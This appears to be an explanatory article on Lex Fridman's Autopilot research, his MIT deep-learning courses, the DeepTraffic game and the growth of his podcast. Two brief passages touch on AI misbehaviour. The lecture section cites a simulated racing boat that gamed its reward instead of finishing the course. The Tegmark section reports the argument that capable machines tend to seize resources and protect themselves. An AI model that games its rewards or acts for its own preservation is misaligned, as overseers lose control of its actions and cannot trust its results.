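*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a related study of 16 Tesla owners, found that as soon as drivers engaged Autopilot, they looked down and at the centre stack more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. The change was immediate rather than a gradual effect of boredom, and it lasted until the drivers were approaching a disengagement.

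These findings contradict the idea that Autopilot leaves attention unchanged. They don't directly contradict the 2019 result, because a driver can look away on a quiet stretch and still take over before a difficult one. They also suggest that the 2019 researchers sampled drivers when they were most attentive, since drivers' behaviour changed as a disengagement approached. Niedermeyer's suspicion that owners performed for the cameras looks weaker too, because people trying to make Autopilot look safe would be unlikely to have taken their hands off the wheel so readily.

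NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* gives the 2019 paper some support from outside MIT. In that study, 120 people borrowed cars with automated steering and speed control for four weeks each, and drove 70,384 miles with both switched on. The researchers judged their behaviour consistent with active supervision. Drivers did other things at the wheel, but the researchers found no connection between this and the use of automation. This larger group makes it harder to dismiss the 2019 result as a product of Tesla enthusiasm. It doesn't refute the AgeLab's glance measurements, which came from Tesla owners who had had much longer to form habits.

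Habits can form quickly, though. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation while they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot monitored driver engagement mainly by measuring small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it showed a visual alert, then added tones. If the driver still did nothing, it slowed the car and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip, a penalty known as a lockout.

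The researchers recorded 3,858 alerts over 12,161 miles on Autopilot. The alert rates below are statistical estimates per 1,000 Autopilot miles, and the lockouts are totals for all 14 drivers.

| Week | Alerts that ended at the silent stage | Alerts that escalated | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before it responded in an unpleasant way. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time around silent alerts that they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The shares spent looking off the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by nine points. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

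In about half of the silent alerts, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to register. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only around alerts, so their percentages don't describe driving in general.

This study, which Mueller and colleagues published in a journal in May 2025, didn't measure tricky situations or the quality of takeovers, so it can't overturn the 2019 result either. But it complicates the 2019 paper's explanation that drivers become vigilant by learning the system's limits. These drivers learned the limits of the alerts, and used that knowledge both to respond sooner and to do other things in between. Drivers also differed greatly. Four accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them for 12. Someone like that might never volunteer for a study through an owners' forum, and with only 34 participants, one absence could change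 the result.

The 2019 paper supports only the conclusion that a few dozen Tesla owners, using an early version of Autopilot that often needed help, took over in time whenever the researchers could check. It gives no reliable failure rate for Autopilot users as a whole, and the later measurements give good reason to doubt that prompt takeovers prove steady attention.

### His MIT posts after 2019

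By 2021, when the glance study came out, Fridman no longer worked on MIT-AVT. Electrek wrote that he "was previously leading" the project, which somewhat overstates his role. Secondary accounts agree that he moved to an unpaid role at MIT in 2019 but differ on whether it was in the AgeLab or the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. They don't attribute the move to the dispute over the Autopilot study.

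According to his MIT page, Fridman has been a research scientist at the university without a break and is now at the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems. His stated research topics are human-AI interaction, robotics and machine learning. Until about the end of 2025 he also did research for the Center for Complex Engineering Systems, which MIT ran jointly with King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, a Saudi research institution.

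The page lists 25 papers, almost all on wireless networks, authentication or driving. One of them, on a system called CLERA, continues his AgeLab work on mental load. CLERA uses a single neural network to locate the parts of the eye, detect blinks and estimate how hard the driver is thinking, at more than 38 frames a second. It classified mental load correctly 66.58% of the time on recordings of real driving. Another paper, *Arguing Machines*, proposes a way for people to supervise an AI system whose workings they can't inspect, and tests it partly on Tesla's automated steering.

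The 2019 Autopilot paper is not on the list. This may mean little, because *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, in which Fridman argued for shared control, is also missing.

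## From open MIT lectures to the Lex Fridman Podcast

In January 2017, while still studying drivers, Fridman began teaching a short MIT course, 6.S094: Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars. A year later he added 6.S099, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability of a machine to do everything people can do at least as well as they can. He opened both courses to the public and posted the lectures online. The podcast grew out of conversations he recorded for 6.S099.

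6.S094 introduced beginners to deep learning through the single problem of building a self-driving car. MIT's *Lectures on Deep Learning, Robotics, and AI* lists five lectures by Fridman in the first year and two by guests. One guest was Sertac Karaman, who later became director of the laboratory where Fridman now works. In 2018 and 2019, most of the guests on self-driving came from companies, including Waymo, Aurora and Aptiv. In January 2018, *Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, a post on the developer blog JetsonHacks, quoted Fridman's plan to release a lecture every other day until all 20 lectures and guest talks were out. "It's important to me to make this course free and open to everyone," he said.

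### DeepTraffic

The AgeLab's gaze software learned from frames that people had labelled, whereas in reinforcement learning a program isn't given the right answers. It tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, often long afterwards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Fridman's students practised this on DeepTraffic, a competition that ran in a web browser so that they didn't have to install anything.

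Fridman, Terwilliger and Jenik (2018), in *DeepTraffic*, describe a simulated highway with seven lanes and 20 cars. A neural network controls one or more red cars, and the white cars move at random. Entrants chose the network's size and settings, pressed a button to train it, and submitted the result to a public leaderboard. The project's documentation, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, sets out the network's task:

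- What it observes: part of a grid laid over the road. Each cell holds the speed of the car occupying it or, if the cell is empty, 80 miles an hour, the speed limit. The entrant decides how far ahead, behind and to the sides the grid extends.
- What it can do: accelerate, slow down, move left, move right or carry on as before. It chooses once every 30 frames.
- What it is for: getting through the traffic as fast as possible.

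A safety system prevents all crashes. It makes a car match the speed of the one in front at a distance of four cells, halves that speed if the gap is smaller, and blocks any lane change into an occupied space. The network therefore only has to learn how to avoid getting stuck.

Nearly all entrants used a method called deep Q-learning. For each of the five actions, the network estimates Q, the total future reward to expect after taking it, and the car usually takes the action with the highest estimate. During training it sometimes acts at random instead, because otherwise it might never discover anything better. After each action, the algorithm compares the old estimate with a new one:

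new estimate = reward just received + γ × (highest Q in the new situation)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the network valued accelerating at 5.0, the car accelerated and received a reward of 1.0, and the highest value for any action in its new position is 4.8. If γ is 0.9, the new estimate is 1.0 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.32, so the algorithm adjusts the network to raise the original estimate slightly. It also stores past experiences and trains the network on random samples of them, so that the most recent stretch of road doesn't dominate the training.

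At a γ of 0.9, a reward 20 decisions away counts for 12% of its value, and at 0.99 it counts for 82%. This matters in traffic because a car that speeds up behind two slow ones gains at once but is then boxed in, while one that brakes and changes lanes gains only later. Fridman and colleagues found that raising γ nearly always improved the score.

By the time of the paper, the site had received 24,013 submissions, and the researchers drew their conclusions from more than 13,000 of them. Larger and deeper networks did better but needed longer training. Seeing far ahead helped, but seeing more than about five cells behind added little. The researchers were surprised that memory of earlier moments didn't help. A network playing a video game needs several images because a single one doesn't show which way a ball is moving, but DeepTraffic's networks didn't need earlier moments because the grid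 already contains every car's speed.

These lessons are only correlations, since the entrants chose their own settings. Someone who built a large network probably also spent more time on everything else. Entrants could also have gained a little on the leaderboard by resubmitting the same network until it got a lucky score. In the 2017 MIT lecture that introduced the game, Fridman explained that the score was the median speed over ten runs, and that entrants could resubmit as often as they liked and keep their best result. The researchers later found that the score took about 100 runs to settle to within about 0.1.

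Fridman's demonstration network averaged 56.56 miles an hour, and registered students had to reach 65. Early competitors said nothing could beat 73. After someone did, 74 became the supposed limit. The best entries eventually reached 76, and luck doesn't explain the overall progress.

Fridman ended the 2017 lecture by warning that "you can't trust your first estimates of a reward function" in a system that will operate in the real world. His example was a simulated racing boat that had learned to collect points in the middle of the course instead of finishing. The warning also applies to his own game, DeepTraffic, where speed is a harmless goal only because the safety system overrules the network.

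### AI safety in the AGI course

In the opening lecture of 6.S099 at MIT in 2018, Fridman called safety and ethics "fundamental, extremely important questions", but said it was not constructive to consider them "without also deeply considering the black box of the actual methods". He meant the inner workings of an AGI system, which he thought public discussion skipped, going straight to whether robots would kill everyone or bring about a utopia.

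He also warned engineers against the opposite mistake of thinking "I'm just a scientist." Referring to the development of nuclear weapons, he said that engineers should prevent the harms they can foresee. He believed that human-level AI was very far away, but added that it might not be far away in time, since a single breakthrough could change everything. He compared researchers to people feeling for a light switch in a dark room of unknown size.

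His wording wasn't consistent. Elsewhere in the lecture he said the class needed to explore how far away AGI was "before" considering its effect on society, which goes further than saying the two belong together. Studying them together is sensible, because it is hard to make a system safe without knowing how it works. But putting the distance question first conflicts with his own point about breakthroughs. If AGI could arrive suddenly, people who wait for a good estimate may start on safety too late.

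The programme was mostly about methods. Of the eight guests whose talks MIT lists for the AGI course, only Richard Moyes, who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, worked mainly on policy. The others included Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI, and Marc Raibert, head of the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Fridman said the inventor Ray Kurzweil would also discuss the future impact of AI, and he planned later sessions on ethics and bias.

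One of the projects, EthicalCar, did combine ethics with method. It added unpredictable pedestrians to DeepTraffic and included human life in the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Students had to decide how much speed to give up to avoid hurting people and express that trade-off as a number, though the exercise gave them no way to determine the right number. Fridman called the trade-off an engineering question and pointed out that governments and insurers already put a price on human life.

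### How the course became a podcast

One guest, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, asked to have a conversation with Fridman instead of giving a talk. He told the class this would be "a little bit challenging and fun". He also announced that the course would continue after its two weeks in January, with more speakers and with conversations on video.

According to *The Idiot*, a 2025 profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, Fridman had an earlier YouTube series called *Take It Uneasy*, in which he interviewed mostly people from the judo world.

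Fridman begins *Max Tegmark*, the conversation that became the first episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, by explaining that he recorded it as part of the course 6.S099. Tegmark is an MIT physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology. Fridman asks viewers to subscribe if they want more "videos" and directs them to the course website for other lectures and conversations, but he doesn't mention a podcast. He also apologises for the sound, because a local radio station had bled into the recording and nobody in his group was an audio engineer.

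This explains why the show has two launch dates. Video listings date the episode to 19 April 2018, when the interview series began on YouTube. Podcast listings date it to 26 August 2018, when the same conversation came out as audio under the title Artificial Intelligence Podcast. CJR uses the April date, which is better for the start of the series, though August is better for the start of the podcast in the strict sense. The audio version kept its link with the course, and the Lex Fridman Podcast page for the episode describes it as "part of MIT course on Artificial General Intelligence". When Tegmark returned for episode 155, Fridman reminded listeners that their earlier conversation had been episode number one.

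On AI risk, Tegmark argued that the danger is competence, not malice. People drove a species of rhinoceros to extinction because they were more intelligent and had different goals, not because they hated it. A machine with almost any goal will also tend to acquire resources and protect itself, since a robot can't cook dinner if someone destroys it on the way to the shop. Researchers have to make an AGI understand human goals, adopt them and keep them, while society decides whose values to use. Tegmark wanted to start with "kindergarten ethics" that nearly everyone accepts, such as an autopilot refusing to fly into a mountain.

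Tegmark's argument is a partial answer to Fridman's lecture. His reasoning about goals applies to any sufficiently capable machine, so people can learn something about the risk before they know how such a machine will work. But his remedies depend on the design. He wanted neural networks that people could understand, and preferably mathematical proofs of what they would do. He found a proof that a car would never swerve into oncoming traffic more reassuring than a report that it had never crashed.

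### From AI researchers to heads of government

Most of the early guests worked in computing. *Lexicap*, a collection of captions for the show, lists Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, as the guest on episode 6, followed by AI researchers such as Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Leslie Kaelbling.

In April 2019, Fridman interviewed Elon Musk at Tesla's headquarters for episode 18. The invitation followed the Autopilot study that Musk had quoted in the company's defence. CJR describes the interview as short and highly technical, and credits it with raising the show's viewership from thousands to millions. It also made other technology executives easier to book, and Jack Dorsey, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman appeared later.

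Fridman was also choosing guests from other fields. In episode 60 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview with the theoretical physicist Jim Gates, he told listeners he had been speaking to philosophers, mathematicians, physicists and economists as well as computer scientists. He presented this as part of the original subject because he saw AI as "much bigger than deep learning". That reasoning fits a physicist or a philosopher fairly well, but it applies less easily to the politicians he interviewed later.

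In 2020 Fridman renamed the Artificial Intelligence Podcast the Lex Fridman Podcast. The Toyota Research Institute still used the old name that August, but outsiders may just have been slow to notice the change.

His guests have since included Indian prime minister Narendra Modi, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky and, in September 2024, Donald Trump. The Boston Globe reported that his YouTube channel had 3.6 million subscribers in February 2024. By December 2025 it had 4.88 million, an increase of 36% in 22 months, and about 855 million views. These figures measure reach better than attention, because subscribing is free and a view of a three-hour interview may last only a few minutes. They also leave out people who listen on other platforms.

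AI remains a regular subject of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. In 2026, Fridman devoted episode 490 to the state of the field, including language models, forecasts of AGI and competition between China and the United States. In the next episode, he spoke to Peter Steinberger about OpenClaw, an open-source project for AI agents. But the podcast's description now lists 23 topics, with AI ninth, and the guest on episode 497 was Don Lincoln, a particle physicist.

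### The dispute over his interviewing

In his 2020 introduction to episode 128 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Michael Malice*, Fridman said that he tried to be open-minded and "let my curiosity drive the conversation". He asked listeners to be patient if he said something wrong, and promised to try to correct it on social media or in later conversations. According to CJR, he has also told listeners that he is "not a journalist nor a documentary filmmaker". He compares himself to the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, who meets worldly people without guile.

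He gave a fuller defence in another episode, using the example of an interview with Hitler in 1941. He said most journalists would push back to show colleagues and the public that they were on the right side, but that an interviewer who wanted to understand Hitler should empathise with him.

Frank Wilczek, an MIT physicist and Nobel laureate, told the Boston Globe in 2024 that Fridman helps people understand science at a higher intellectual level than many science journalists do. Manolis Kellis, a computational biologist at MIT, said Fridman listens to learn and invites the audience to learn with him.

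His critics focus mainly on politics. Helen Lewis wrote in The Atlantic in September 2024 that Fridman had let Trump make false claims about a dispute at Arlington National Cemetery unchallenged. She also objected that he interviews personal friends, such as Ivanka Trump and Jared Kushner. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, accepted in 2023 that Fridman was no ideologue and seemed to want to understand both the left and the right, but argued that his neutrality leaves falsehoods uncorrected. Robinson told CJR that interviewers have a moral responsibility to be informed and to challenge such claims, because the audience "won't necessarily realize" that it is hearing propaganda.

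Fridman declined to speak to CJR's reporter, whose article gives further examples. When Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that the CIA was the world's biggest funder of journalism, Fridman nodded along. When Netanyahu defended Israeli settlements by appealing to an ancestral homeland, Fridman stayed silent. Nodding along to Kennedy was the clearer failing, because Kennedy was making a factual claim that few listeners could check. Netanyahu was making a political argument that listeners could recognise as his own, so staying silent may not have been a failing at all.

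Much of the disagreement disappears when the interviews are separated by subject, because Wilczek and Kellis can be right about the science interviews while Lewis and Robinson are right about the political ones. A physicist explaining antimatter seldom has a reason to mislead anyone, and a patient host who asks simple questions is useful to listeners who know little. But a candidate a few weeks before an election has a strong reason to mislead.

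Fridman's example of Hitler also makes the choice look starker than it is, because an interviewer can try to understand people and still tell them that a statement is untrue. Fridman did something like this when Trump called Kamala Harris a communist. He replied that many listeners, himself included, didn't think she was one, and the conversation carried on. But when Trump then called her a Marxist, Fridman answered that her father was the Marxist. The New Yorker spoke to her father and found that this was also false. To avoid that mistake, Fridman needed preparation rather than curiosity. A later correction on social media, of the kind he promised in 2020, would reach only some of the people who heard it.

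Siobhan McHugh, who studies podcasts at the University of Wollongong in Australia, is more worried about incentives. She told CJR that the show is "glorified PR", although she thinks listeners can still learn from it. In her account, Fridman lets guests present themselves as they want to be seen, which attracts more famous guests, who bring more listeners. CJR adds that leaders who can reach millions this way have less reason to answer harder questions elsewhere. That seems plausible, but the effect is hard to measure because many politicians avoided hostile interviewers long before podcasts existed.

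Fridman says that groups across the political spectrum attack him equally, depending on the guest, and that he hasn't shaped the show to please one audience. He has interviewed both Bernie Sanders and Trump, and said that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned him down. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of partisanship, but not to Robinson's complaint, because a host who lets both sides make false claims still leaves his listeners misinformed.
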